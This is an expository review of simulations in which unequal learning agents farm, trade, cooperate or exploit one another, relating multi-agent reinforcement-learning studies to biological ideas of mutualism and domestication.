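# Domestication and mutualism in simulations of unequal learning agents

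## Mutualism, domestication and learning agents: the terms and the question

Researchers in artificial intelligence and evolutionary biology both build simulations in which unequal agents share a world. An agent is a program that senses some of its surroundings and acts on them. Over many rounds, the agents learn from experience or evolve by selection. Often one has an advantage, such as access to food the other cannot reach, longer sight or a wider choice of actions. This stronger agent may end up helping the weaker one, farming it, exploiting it or ignoring it, even if no programmer specified any of these outcomes. What determines which outcome occurs? And when a stronger agent keeps a weaker one fed, does it give any weight to the weaker agent's welfare or only have a use for it, given that the behaviour can look the same in both cases?

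### Terms from biology

Biologists usually classify relationships between species by who benefits, as Vostinar, Skocelas and colleagues (2021) do in *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution*. In mutualism, both species benefit. In parasitism, one benefits and the other is harmed, though rarely killed at once. In commensalism, one benefits and the other is unaffected. Bed bugs, which live on human blood, are parasites. The wolves from which dogs descend may have begun as commensals, drawn to human camps long before people benefited from them. Exploitation is broader than parasitism and covers any relationship in which one party gains and the other does worse than it would have alone.

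Longfin damselfish and tiny mysid shrimps on the reefs of Belize are a well-measured example of mutualism. The damselfish tend patches of algae and chase other fish away, and swarms of the shrimps shelter in some of the patches. Brooker, Casey and colleagues (2020), in *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism*, tested how each side benefits. When they removed the damselfish, predators struck at the shrimps a mean of 10.6 times, against 0.4 where the fish stayed. Damselfish with shrimps chased more intruders and fed less than those without, but they were in better condition, with larger energy stores in the liver, probably because the shrimps' waste fertilises the algae.

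Any such verdict needs a no-interaction baseline, which is what each party would have got if the other did not exist. Comparing 30 fish that had shrimps with 30 that had none comes close to this baseline. Nobody can run that comparison for people and their livestock. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, point out that farming gave humans more food but also worse teeth, and that measles most likely came from a cattle virus, so a net gain in human fitness is hard to prove. In a simulation, the experimenter can get the baseline by deleting one agent and running the world again.

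The baseline is different from the disagreement point, which is what a party gets if the two parties meet but fail to agree. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, distinguishes them in a bargaining model of unequal partners because a stronger party can do damage, and the weaker party's disagreement point may then be worse than what it had before they met.

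Domestication is a relationship in which one party gains substantial control over the reproduction and care of the other. Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, are a clear example, because people decide which birds breed, and they incubate the eggs, heat the sheds and mix the feed. Biologists have not agreed on a definition. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, compare about fifty published definitions on nine points, including whether one organism must control the other and whether each must benefit. Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, defines it as a specialised mutualism in which one species controls another's fitness to get resources or services. This definition requires both control and mutual benefit, and it includes insects that farm fungi. Lord and colleagues require neither, and call a population domestic if it cannot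 sustain itself outside a human-made environment. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects that this definition would include bed bugs and exclude broilers.

Defining domestication by control suits simulations because the definition doesn't require humans, an experimenter can measure control (who decides when the other reproduces, and who feeds it), and the definition leaves open whether the controlled party gains. It makes the damselfish a borderline case, though. Brooker and colleagues count the fish as domesticators, but they document the fish protecting the shrimps, not managing their breeding.

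### Many offspring, poor lives

Biologists measure benefit in fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring an organism leaves. By that measure, chickens have done very well. Bennett, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere*, put the number alive in 2016 at 22.7 billion, about fifteen times the population of the most common wild bird, the red-billed quelea.

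Individual broilers have done badly. Their wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, can live three to eleven years in captivity, but farmers slaughter broilers at five to seven weeks. Breeders have selected for muscle that grows faster than the heart and lungs can support, and lameness is common. In one study that Bennett and colleagues cite, keeping the birds to nine weeks instead of five raised their death rate sevenfold. In *Industrial farming is one of the worst crimes in history* (2015), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that domesticated species have become numerous in ways that make individual animals suffer.

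The broilers' parents are more instructive because they are the birds that reproduce. They carry the same genes for appetite and growth but must live for 60 to 70 weeks. If they eat freely they become obese and less fertile, so producers ration them. According to Weaver, Bielke and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of feed and water provision strategies*, the ration during rearing can be as much as 80% below what the birds would choose to eat, and the birds show signs of hunger such as restlessness and repetitive pecking at objects. Unrestricted feeding causes lameness, heart failure and early death, so both regimes harm the hen. *Food restriction reduces neurogenesis in the avian hippocampal formation* (2017) gives the field's name for this dilemma, the "Broiler Breeder Paradox". Rationing yields more chicks, so a relationship can meet the biologist's test for mutualism, with fitness up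 on both sides, while the domesticated animal goes hungry for much of its life.

Measuring the benefit to a weaker partner by removing the stronger one can also mislead. Broilers can no longer survive without human care, so they would die if the farmers vanished, and a naive comparison would count the farm as a great benefit to them. Similarly, after many generations under a stronger agent's care, a weaker agent in a simulation may have lost the ability to live alone. Deleting the stronger agent then measures the dependence that the relationship itself created. Comparing the weaker agent with its own ancestor is fairer. For real animals that ancestor has nearly always died out or changed, as Lord and colleagues note, but a computer can store every generation of a simulation.

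### How the agents learn or evolve

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step, the simulated world has a state, which includes the position of every plant and agent and the energy each agent has left. The agent receives an observation, which usually covers only part of that state, such as the squares around it. It then takes an action, such as moving, eating or planting a seed, and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent chooses actions that bring in more reward over time.

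The discount factor, written γ and set between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count when an agent maximizes reward over time. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power *t*. For example, an agent might choose between eating a seed now for a reward of 1 and planting it to collect a reward of 10 five steps later. The harvest is worth about 5.9 now if γ is 0.9, so planting is better, but only about 0.3 if γ is 0.5, so the agent eats the seed. An agent may therefore fail to farm simply because its designer chose a low γ.

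When several agents learn in one world, theorists call the problem a Markov game, or stochastic game. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, set out the version in which each agent sees only part of the state. Agent *i* looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \cdots\right], \qquad r_{i,k} = R_i(x_k, \mathbf{a}_k, x_{k+1})$$

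Here $\pi_i$ is agent *i*'s policy and $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other agents' policies. At step *k* the world is in state $x_k$, the agents simultaneously take the joint action $\mathbf{a}_k$, and the world moves to state $x_{k+1}$. The reward function $R_i$ gives agent *i*'s reward for that step, $r_{i,k}$, based on $x_k$, $\mathbf{a}_k$ and $x_{k+1}$. Powers of γ discount later rewards, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance.

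The other agents' policies are part of agent *i*'s problem, so the problem keeps changing while they are still learning. The formula has no separate term for how well the others do. Another agent's condition can affect agent *i*'s total only if it changes what happens next in the world, and so what reward agent *i* can collect later, or if the designer wrote it into $R_i$.

The simplest artificial life systems have no reward. Programs copy themselves with random errors, and those that copy themselves fastest fill the limited space. Vostinar and colleagues call fitness in such systems implicit because no outside formula scores the organisms. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, programs competed for computer memory, and shorter ones spread because they took less time to copy. Then parasites appeared that had lost their own copying instructions and ran their neighbours'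 instead, and the hosts evolved resistance. Mutualism never arose there unaided, but when Ray wrote by hand two species that each held half of the copying code, the pair persisted.

Selection changes a population over generations, while learning changes one agent within its lifetime. Many simulations use both, so an agent inherits its starting network, or even its reward function, and then learns. To study a trained agent's motives, an experimenter can read its reward function. A purely evolved agent has no reward function, so the experimenter can learn what its helpfulness depends on only by changing the conditions and observing its behaviour.

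### What makes one agent stronger

Most kinds of inequality correspond to some part of the formula. A designer can change how the world responds, so that only one agent can reach the fruit on tall trees. One agent can have actions that the other lacks, or the same actions with larger effects. One can observe more of the state or receive larger rewards. The formula has all agents acting at once, but a designer can let one commit first and leave the other to respond. Speed of learning depends on the training procedure, which is outside the game. There, one agent may get a larger network, more practice or bigger adjustments after each trial.

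Demir and colleagues tested unequal rewards and unequal actions, and left unequal resources and learning ability to later work. In Coins, one of their test games, a red and a blue agent gather coins of both colours. An agent gets 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. This is a social dilemma because each agent gains by taking every coin it can, but both are worse off if both do so. In the version with unequal rewards, the first agent gets 1.5 per coin and loses 3 when the second takes a coin of its colour. The second agent gets 0.5 per coin and loses 1 when the first does the same.

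In their version with unequal actions, one agent had a special power. Whenever it took a coin of the other's colour, only coins of its own colour appeared for the next 25 steps. When both agents learned selfishly, the agent with the power earned less than the ordinary one, because the ordinary agent collected the new coins at the other's expense. An extra ability therefore does not guarantee a better outcome once the other agent has adapted to it. A bigger reward does not make an agent stronger either, since doubling every reward of an agent that is alone in its environment leaves its best policy unchanged. The stronger agent is better defined by what it can reach, do, know or work out in a given environment, and we can then measure which agent does better.

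### Useful, or valued

Suppose a stronger agent can feed a weaker one 2 units of food a day. If fed, the weaker agent gathers 5 units of food for the stronger one and ends the day with 6 units of energy. If not, it gathers nothing and ends the day with no energy.

If the stronger agent's reward is its own food, feeding the weaker agent gives it a reward of 5 − 2 = 3, so it learns to feed. Another stronger agent's reward is its own food plus half of the weaker agent's energy. The half is a coupling weight, which sets how strongly another agent's condition counts in an agent's own reward. Feeding gives this second agent a reward of 3 + (0.5 × 6) = 6, so it also learns to feed, and an observer could not tell the two agents apart by watching them.

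Then the weaker agent's gathering becomes worthless to the stronger one, perhaps because the stronger one has found a way to gather for itself. The agent rewarded only in food now loses 2 by feeding the weaker agent, and with more training it stops. The agent with the coupling weight still gains −2 + 3 = 1, so it keeps feeding. The agent that stopped had instrumental concern, meaning that it helped because the weaker agent's welfare served its own reward. The agent that continued had final concern, which means giving weight to another's welfare even when that brings no other benefit.

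Final concern can also be too small to affect behavior. In this example the weight has to exceed one third. At 0.3, feeding is worth −2 + 1.8 = −0.2 to the stronger agent, so the weaker one starves even though the stronger one's reward includes its welfare. Because a policy is a learned rule, an agent with purely instrumental concern will keep feeding the other after the benefit is removed, until further training changes the rule. A test that removes the benefit and watches only briefly can therefore mistake this continued feeding for final concern.

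Mohseni makes a related distinction between exchange mutualisms, which would still leave both parties better off if the stronger one did not care about the weaker at all, and care mutualisms, which would not. The label describes the relationship and not the motive, so both pairs in the example count as exchange mutualisms while the weaker agent is still gathering 5 units a day, including the pair in which the stronger agent has final concern.

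The agent with the coupling weight also only collects reward. The distinction concerns what that reward contains, not whether the agent feels anything. Similarly, "welfare" in a simulation means a stand-in that the experimenter can count, such as energy, accumulated reward or survival. Mohseni, who counts payoffs, also makes no claim about inner states. The choice of stand-in can determine the conclusion in advance. In a simulation of the rationed hen, the keeper would look benevolent if welfare were measured by survival and offspring, but would appear to be starving the hen if it were measured by how much she gets to eat.

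## How learning agents domesticate plants

Farming gives an agent control over a plant's growth, and learning agents can discover it without instruction. In *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) put four untrained agents into a small world where they could gather wild food easily or earn more reward by tending a crop. In some settings the agents stopped gathering and farmed instead.

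### A crop, a weed and wild food

The world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells with a 5 by 5 patch of water in the middle. Three kinds of plant grow in this world. The crop can be the agents' best source of food, the weed provides no food and crowds out the crop, and the wild plant comes up at random and needs no care.

A year lasts 40 steps, half summer and half winter. The crop and the weed grow in summer, scatter seeds onto neighbouring cells during its last ten steps, and die when winter begins. At the start of the next summer each cell sprouts a crop plant, a weed or nothing, by a weighted draw. In a cell with $s_1$ crop seeds and $s_2$ weed seeds, the crop's weight in the draw depends on

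$$g_1 = \frac{\alpha_1 s_1}{1 + \beta_{21} s_2}$$

where $\alpha_1$ is the crop's basic germination rate and $\beta_{21}$ sets how strongly weed seeds suppress it. The weed has a matching formula, and Hamon and colleagues chose the constants to favour it. If nobody tends the crop, it dwindles almost to nothing, according to Hamon (2025), in *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis with an earlier version of the simulation.

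Each agent sees the 11 by 11 block of cells around it, what it is carrying and the time of the season. It has five kinds of action:

- move one cell
- pick up water or a seed
- drop what it is carrying
- harvest a plant
- protect the 3 by 3 block around it, which stops any agent from removing crop plants there for one step.

To pull up a weed, an agent harvests it, which costs a little and earns nothing.

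A wild plant is always worth 1, before the small penalty for harvesting. The crop is the better food only if somebody waters it, because its value depends on its growth and on how many steps its soil has been wet that season. By the published formula, a full-grown crop plant is worth 0.5 on dry soil and 5.5 if its soil has been wet for ten steps.

Each agent has its own neural network, trained only on that agent's experience. The network takes in a stretch of the agent's past observations, actions and rewards. The agent's reward is the value of the plants it harvests, minus penalties for its actions. It gets no reward for what other agents eat or for the state of the field. Training runs for a million episodes of 1,024 steps, each from a new random start. A seasonal cycle is 40 steps, so an episode should last about 25 cycles, as Hamon and colleagues say in their methods section, though they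 give 40 elsewhere.

### When the agents start to farm

Hamon and colleagues varied the discount factor γ and how fast the wild plant grew. Farming appeared only where wild food was scarce and γ was high. In their successful example, γ was 0.999.

That value is very close to 1, but the rewards of farming come slowly. With γ at 0.999, a harvest one year away keeps 96% of its value and a harvest ten years away keeps 67%. At 0.99 those figures are 67% and 2%, so an agent has little reason to build up a field over many seasons. The thesis compared 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999, and farming emerged fully only at 0.999. Agents with low γ kept roaming for wild food even when there was hardly any.

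Where wild food was plentiful, the agents didn't discover farming, even though Hamon found that it would have earned them more. An agent that already gathers well loses food whenever it tries carrying water or pulling weeds, and a single clumsy attempt earns nothing back. Gathering is therefore a local optimum, meaning that every small change leaves the agent worse off although a large one would leave it better off. Consistent with this, farming appeared more readily when Hamon strengthened the part of the training that rewards agents for varying their actions. Those results were preliminary, with three runs for each setting.

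The successful run went through three phases. At first the agents lived on wild plants. In a transition phase they watered more, the crop multiplied, and they moved less and ate less wild food. After about 500,000 episodes they were settled farmers who watered heavily and hardly gathered.

The trained agents also changed their behavior with the seasons, pulling weeds in summer and spreading water and crop seeds in winter. The rules of the simulation explain most of this. Weeds exist as plants only in summer, and removing one before the last ten steps stops it from seeding the field. A crop seed dropped in winter is in place for the draw at the start of summer, and water dropped late in winter may still be in the soil when the crop sprouts. Untrained agents did much the same things in both seasons, and the crop fared no better with them than with no agents.

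The trained agents planted beside the water, which shortened their trips and kept weeds from spreading into the field from that side. In most runs, every agent did some of each task, but in one run that Hamon describes, a single agent did all the watering while another did most of the planting.

### Why farming persists

Hamon and colleagues then varied the supply of wild food during training. They started with plenty, gradually reduced it until the agents took up farming, and then restored it to the original level. The agents kept farming, although they had been gatherers at that same level earlier in training. This dependence on past conditions is known as hysteresis, and Hamon and colleagues call this case a lock-in.

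To find out where hysteresis could come from, they wrote a reduced model with no learning and no map. A fraction *A* of the population farms and the rest forage. The crop, the weed and the wild plant cover shares $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ of the land. Whichever way of life has the higher payoff spreads:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A(1-A)(\pi_A - \pi_F)$$

Here $\pi_A$ is a farmer's payoff and $\pi_F$ is a forager's. The factor $A(1-A)$ is zero when everyone forages or everyone farms, so either state can last, and it does if a few people who switched to the other way of life would do worse.

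With the constants that Hamon and colleagues used, subtracting one payoff from the other gives

$$\pi_A - \pi_F = s(P_3) - 0.7 - 0.54\,P_2 - 0.6\,P_1$$

where $s(P_3)$ is the cost to foragers of searching for wild plants, which rises as those plants get scarcer. Every other term counts against farming, even the one for the crop. In these equations farming wins only when searching costs enough.

The wild plant's share settles at

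$$P_3 = \frac{\mu}{\mu + H}$$

where μ is how fast it regrows and *H* is how often people come across it and harvest it. *H* is 1 if everyone forages and 1.4 if everyone farms, because Hamon and colleagues assume that farmers encounter wild plants more often. At μ = 1, wild plants cover 50% of a foragers' world but only 42% of a farmers' world. Farmers keep wild food scarce, and that scarcity makes foraging a poor alternative.

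This produces two thresholds. Suppose searching stops being worthwhile once wild plants cover less than 48% of the land. As μ falls, foragers reach that point at about 0.92 and switch to farming. Once they farm, wild plants don't return to 48% until μ is about 1.29, or 1.4 times as high. (The weed and crop terms would shift the second figure somewhat.) Between the thresholds, either foraging or farming can last, depending on which the population already practices. In their own run, Hamon and colleagues lowered μ from 1.2 to 0.8 and then raised it back to 1.2. The population switched to farming as μ fell and did not switch back when it rose.

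Something else must also lock the learning agents into farming. Their world resets every episode, so only their policies carry over, not their fields or any shortage of wild plants. If farming earns more reward than gathering even when wild food is plentiful, as the thesis reports, then agents that have learned to farm have no reason to unlearn it, while agents that never learned cannot easily start. On that reading, the farmers are no worse off than they were as gatherers.

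Hamon and colleagues call the change "effectively irreversible", but this is stronger than their experiment supports, because they returned wild food to its earlier level and did not raise it further. In their reduced model, foraging comes back once μ passes the upper threshold, and enough wild food might also reverse the change in the learning agents.

### Groups larger than five

Farming did not appear with more than about five agents. Hamon and colleagues attribute this to cheaters, agents that eat the crop and leave the work to others. Agents have an incentive to cheat because anyone can harvest a plant that somebody else watered. If watering adds 5 to a plant's value and all agents are equally likely to harvest it, a lone agent gains the full 5 from watering, but an agent in a group of ten can expect only 0.5.

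The evidence that cheating caused the failure is weaker. For each group size, Hamon and colleagues report how much of the crop grew and how much watering, weeding and gathering the most active agent did. In large groups, even the most active agent was not farming by the end of training, so there were no hard-working farmers for others to exploit. Cheats may have driven farmers out earlier, or the group may never have discovered farming. In the thesis's runs with four agents, where farming did take hold, every agent contributed and Hamon saw no strong free-riding. The limit on group size is also sensitive to the setup, rising from about five agents to about ten when agents kept their positions from one episode to the next.

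Farming returned in large groups when Hamon and colleagues let agents reproduce. When an agent's total reward passes an upper threshold, a copy with the same policy joins at the next episode. An agent whose reward falls below a lower threshold disappears. In conditions that favour farming, the population grew towards its cap of 32, and the crop kept increasing after the population stopped growing. Where farming did not emerge, the population stayed at about 15.

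This copying is a form of selection, because agents that do well leave copies and agents that do badly die. It differs from ordinary natural selection only in that a copy inherits what its parent learned during its life. Hamon and colleagues describe it as a minimal form of social learning that acts as a "firewall" against cheaters, but no agent in the simulation watches another and changes its behaviour as a result.

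Copying does not specifically favour farmers either. Hamon and colleagues point out that cheaters can multiply under the same rules. A cheater that eats as much as a farmer with less effort would reach the upper threshold sooner, and its copies would cheat too. Something else must hold cheaters back. Perhaps copies of farmers already know how to farm, so a large group does not have to discover farming, which it fails to do by itself. Or perhaps cheaters ruin the harvest when they spread, and then die off until the group is small enough for farming to be worthwhile.

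The comparison run had neither copying nor births, so it cannot separate these explanations. Two further runs would help. In one, each newcomer would copy a random agent, which keeps inheritance but removes the advantage of success. In the other, the population would stay fixed while living agents imitated the best earners, which is social learning in the usual sense.

### Care without concern

These agents domesticate the crop under the definition based on control, because they decide where its seeds go, remove its competitor and water it. There are also far more crop plants than there would be without them. Archaeologists might prefer to call this cultivation, because the plants have no genes and tending them never changes the crop itself. The plants also have no policy, so they cannot resist, bargain or adapt to the farmers, and their number is the only thing in the program that represents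 their welfare.

The farming agents care for the plants only as a means to reward. An agent earns reward only in the step when it harvests something, and the reward does not depend directly on the plants' condition. Someone who watched only the behaviour might still suspect an attachment, because the agents water and guard the crop through the seasons and stay with it when easier food returns.

The lock-in therefore doesn't show that the farmers are concerned for the crop, since bringing back wild food gives them an alternative but leaves the crop as valuable to them as before. A proper test would make the crop worthless to eat, as engines made working horses worthless for pulling, and then continue training. Given this reward function, the agents should stop watering, because carrying water would take time and earn no reward.

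Agents can also produce something like farming in a world with no plants. Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *JaxLife*, evolved agents that eat energy from the ground and can spend energy to make the ground more fertile. The agents could also program robots by sending them messages. In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents began travelling along diagonal stripes of fertile ground, and the robots moved along the same stripes and helped raise their output. Energy use rose sharply, but later the structure collapsed and energy use fell.

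Lu and colleagues call this rudimentary agriculture, but it is soil improvement, since there is no crop whose reproduction the agents could control. The practice also did not become permanent. Ground in JaxLife drifts back to its natural state unless agents maintain it, and every new agent is a slightly altered copy of its parent that cannot retrain its network during its life. Lu and colleagues also warn that results vary wildly with the starting conditions, so one rise and fall is weak evidence of how long such farming usually lasts.

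### Crops that evolve

*Human-Plant Coevolution* (Angourakis, Alcaina-Mateos and colleagues, 2022) includes the heredity that Hamon's crop lacks. Its equations describe a human population and a plant population, each as a whole, so no individual senses or learns anything. Each population contains a range of types, from those that do best alone to those that do best with the other species. Human types differ in behaviour, such as how much they weed or store seed, and plant types differ in their traits.

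At each step, each population grows towards the number its environment can support. For the plants that number is

$$K_P = U_{HP} + U_{bP}$$

up to a limit set by the available land. $U_{HP}$ is the support that people provide and $U_{bP}$ is what the plants get from everything else. The human equation has the same form without the land limit. The larger the share of support that comes from the other species, the more selection favours cooperative types. More people then support more plants, which support more people, although neither species passes the other on to its offspring.

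Angourakis and colleagues ran 10,000 combinations of settings. Both populations changed fully in only a small part of that range. In some runs the plants changed and the people did not, which amounts to domestication without cultivation, and in others the reverse happened. Plants responded to the partnership more readily than people. Nearly every setting had a tipping point that depended on the other settings, so no single cause could explain why farming began in a given run.

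In the main example, the plants come to depend on their relationship with people. The wildest type of plant can sustain a population of 100 without people, but the most domesticated type can sustain only 20, so plant numbers would fall to about that level if people vanished after domestication. The plants are worse off for a while during domestication, because they lose much of their ability to live wild before there are enough people to make up for it.

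Angourakis and colleagues were surprised to find that both populations could change fully even when each domesticated plant fed people less than a wild one had. The plants' greater numbers made up for the difference. The model covers each plant's usefulness to people but not the plant's own condition.

### Wolves near human camps

Simulations of animal domestication have to model animals that choose where to feed and whom to mate with. *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* (Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues, 2025) uses such a simulation to test the idea that wolves began to domesticate themselves by scavenging from human camps. One objection to this idea is that 15,000 years was too short for natural selection to split dogs from wolves.

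Each animal in the model has an age, a sex and a tolerance of humans between 0 and 1. The starting population of 500 is mostly wary, with tolerance centred near 0.1. Each year the animals compete first for human food, and tolerant ones are more likely to get a turn and more likely to succeed. Those that fail compete for wild food, where wariness helps. Any animal that gets neither starves. Survivors may breed, and a pup's tolerance is usually between or close to its parents' values, but one pup in a hundred gets a random value from the whole range.

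Elzinga and colleagues counted a split when the population had two distinct peaks of tolerance for at least 1,500 consecutive years. With their default settings, the population split in 74.2% of runs when females preferred males of similar tolerance, and in none without that preference. The median time to a split was 8,030 years. Two sources of food were not enough to split the population, because under random mating the tolerant and wary animals kept interbreeding.

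The 74.2% figure depends heavily on the default settings. When Elzinga and colleagues varied those settings across wide ranges but kept the mating preference, only 6.7% of runs produced a split. Splits were more likely when human food made up more of the supply and when the total amount of food varied more from year to year. The result therefore counters the objection about time only if wolves chose mates by their tolerance of people. Elzinga and colleagues say that the model cannot prove how dogs arose.

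The model also represents humans only as a share of the wolves' food supply, at most 30% by default. They neither gain from the wolves nor control their breeding. *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?* (Serpell, 2021) describes a fuller account with a later stage, in which people notice that some of the animals warn of danger or track game well, and begin to feed and protect those animals. Serpell is sceptical of the whole account and traces its various versions to an imaginative fable by Konrad Lorenz, a pioneer in the study of animal behaviour. Elzinga and colleagues leave open the objection that people might have killed bold wolves as a threat. In their model, a wolf that loses its fear of people gets more of their scraps, and no human drives it away or takes it in.

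## How agents come to need one another and can choose their partners

Unlike the crop in Hamon's simulation, a weaker agent with its own policy can refuse to help, leave or look for another partner. These options give it bargaining power only if the other side would lose something, so agents have to need each other before either can bargain. In simulations, learning agents have come to need each other by specialising and by trading.

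### Specialists in the Allelopathy game

Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, designed a game, Allelopathy, that rewards agents for specializing in different foods. Two types of shrub, A and B, grow in a field, and each suppresses the growth of the other type nearby. The longer an agent keeps eating one type, the more it earns per shrub, up to 250. If it switches, its reward drops back to 1. Since eating A makes room for B to grow, an agent that eats only A helps any agent that eats only B, and vice versa.

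The agents belong to species, and all members of a species share one neural network. Leibo and colleagues spread 960 agents over 60 separate copies of the game, which they call islands. After each episode, a species moves some of its numbers towards the islands where its members earned most. If $\phi_i$ is the average return of a species on island *i*, and $\mu(i)$ is the share of its members there, the shares shift in the direction that increases

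$$\sum_i \mu(i)\,\bigl(\phi_i - \eta \log \mu(i)\bigr)$$

The term with η keeps a species from crowding onto a single island. If returns stayed fixed, the shares would settle in proportion to $e^{\phi_i/\eta}$, but crowding changes the returns, so the problem the agents face keeps changing. The total size of a species never changes, so it can grow on one island only by shrinking on others.

Leibo and colleagues compared four species of 240 agents each with a single species of 960, and with ordinary training in which the population of each island stayed fixed. The four species with changing populations earned the most, in total and per agent. A species that happened to eat slightly more A at the start got better at eating A, which made B more rewarding for another species. A single species has a harder problem because one network must learn both specialisms and select which one each agent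 should follow.

In a second version, A is common but gives a reward of at most 8 per shrub, while B is rarer and still gives up to 250. The results were similar. Mutualism can therefore hold even when one partner's top reward is about thirty times the other's. The agents themselves all had the same actions and could eat either shrub, and a species' early habits determined its role.

Agents in this game need one another but have almost no leverage over each other. An agent that eats A helps the others only as a side effect of feeding itself, so it could not withhold the help without giving up its own food.

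### Trade beside a campfire

An agent that trades can keep its goods if it gets nothing in return. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) puts four agents on a grid with fruit on the left and greens on the right. At each step, an agent eats a tenth of a unit of whatever it carries and receives a reward of 0.1 for eating one kind of food or 1 for eating both. In the dark, it loses up to 10 in reward per step unless it is beside a campfire in the middle of the grid. The day is too short for an agent to collect both foods. Agents can pick up food or put down half a unit, but the game has no action for trading.

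The agents first learned to forage by day and wait by the fire at night. They did little else at the fire for about 45,000 rounds of training, then began to trade in pairs. Two agents stood a square apart, each put down half a unit of food, and they swapped places to collect what the other had left. Each pair eventually exchanged about 1.5 units of each food a night, close to the practical maximum.

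To find out why the agents kept their distance, Garbus and Pollack took control of one agent in each pair and made it cheat. It either took back its own food after its partner had put some down or went for the partner's food without offering any. Every partner recovered its food in time. The victim of a successful cheat would have lost only about 0.5 in reward, while a completed swap was worth about 4.5, so this defence probably served to make the other agent give food in return. Pairs were worse at guarding against outsiders. When Garbus and Pollack used an agent from the other pair as a thief, it stole from seven of eight pairs.

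In a fifth trial, the agents tolerated something close to theft. One agent had learned to gather both foods for itself and had little reason to trade. Two others, which Garbus and Pollack call Blue and Orange, shared a single patch of fruit, and Pink had a whole patch of greens. Each night Pink put down some greens away from Blue, Orange went to collect them, and Pink and Blue traded undisturbed. When Garbus and Pollack stopped Pink from leaving this food, Orange interfered with the trade. Orange had little to offer, but Pink fed it because it could disrupt the exchange between the others. Similar behaviour appeared in 4 of the 15 trials that Garbus and Pollack ran with the full night penalty. One food was scarcer than the other in ten of those 15.

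Trade depended on how much agents needed one another. When Garbus and Pollack cut the night penalty from 10 to 3, agents stayed out late to gather both foods and traded less, even though they earned less in total. With no penalty, agents sometimes dropped food they would never eat, but others rarely gave anything back.

An agent can be hard to replace simply because the others have learned to trade with it. All four agents in Garbus and Pollack's simulation had the same skills and reward function. When the researchers kept an agent's usual partner away from the fire, some of the new pairs traded almost as much as the old ones, but many did not trade at all.

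### Cutting ties with defectors

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a social dilemma in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) used a version in which mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave each 0. If only one defected, it got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. In some conditions, either player could also cut the connection before a round, in which case they didn't play and both got 0. Each agent had one network for choosing whether to cooperate and another for choosing whether to connect.

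When both agents learned from scratch, they ended up defecting, whether or not they could leave. The option to leave made a difference when one agent always cooperated. If that agent could not leave, its partner learned to exploit it. When it could leave before every round, it learned to connect more often after its partner had cooperated (63.4% of the time) than after its partner had defected (39.9%). Mutual cooperation then fell partway through training but recovered. Being able to leave only every second round was not enough for this recovery.

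Ueshima and colleagues also tried the opposite arrangement, in which one agent always cut ties with a defector but had to learn whether to cooperate. Cooperation did not emerge, probably because two defectors get 0 whether or not they are connected, so neither loses anything when the other leaves. A defector exploiting a cooperator, however, loses 2 a round if the cooperator leaves. The threat of leaving can therefore protect existing cooperation, but it cannot start cooperation in this game. A small payoff for opting out might help, since it is enough to produce almost full cooperation in the model in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022).

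Ueshima's agents also had nobody else to go to. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) reports that selfish learners in a larger society came to cooperate when they could choose partners. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out when this should happen. In their version, a partner's cooperation is worth *b*, and defecting saves an agent *c* in each round. A pair stays together only if both cooperated, and otherwise the agent draws a new partner from the population. Over two rounds, the learning process pushes agents towards cooperation if

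$$b\,\mathrm{Var}(y) - 2c > 0$$

where *y* is the probability that a potential partner cooperates, and Var(*y*) measures how much this differs across the population.

Suppose half the population always cooperates and the other half never does. An agent that defects in the first round has a 50% chance of a cooperative partner in the second. An agent that cooperates keeps a good partner if it has one and otherwise draws again, which raises its chance to 75%. The difference, 0.25, is the variance of *y*, and it is the highest variance any population can have. By this formula, *b* must be more than eight times *c*, though Russell and colleagues state only the weaker condition that *b* must be more than four times *c*. Longer relationships lower the required ratio of *b* to *c*.

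If all agents behave alike, one that leaves a defector will only meet another. Russell and colleagues also proved that, in the average behaviour of their learning agents, always staying with a partner and always switching both end in defection. These agents all face the same payoffs and learn by the same rule.

### Reputation and the cost of judging

An agent can avoid a cheat it has never met if it knows how the cheat treated others. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity. *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) tests it in a population with a majority of 45 agents and a minority of 5. In each interaction, a donor can give up 1 unit of payoff to give a recipient 10. Observers then label the donor good or bad according to a social norm, and agents learn whether to help based on the recipient's label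 and group.

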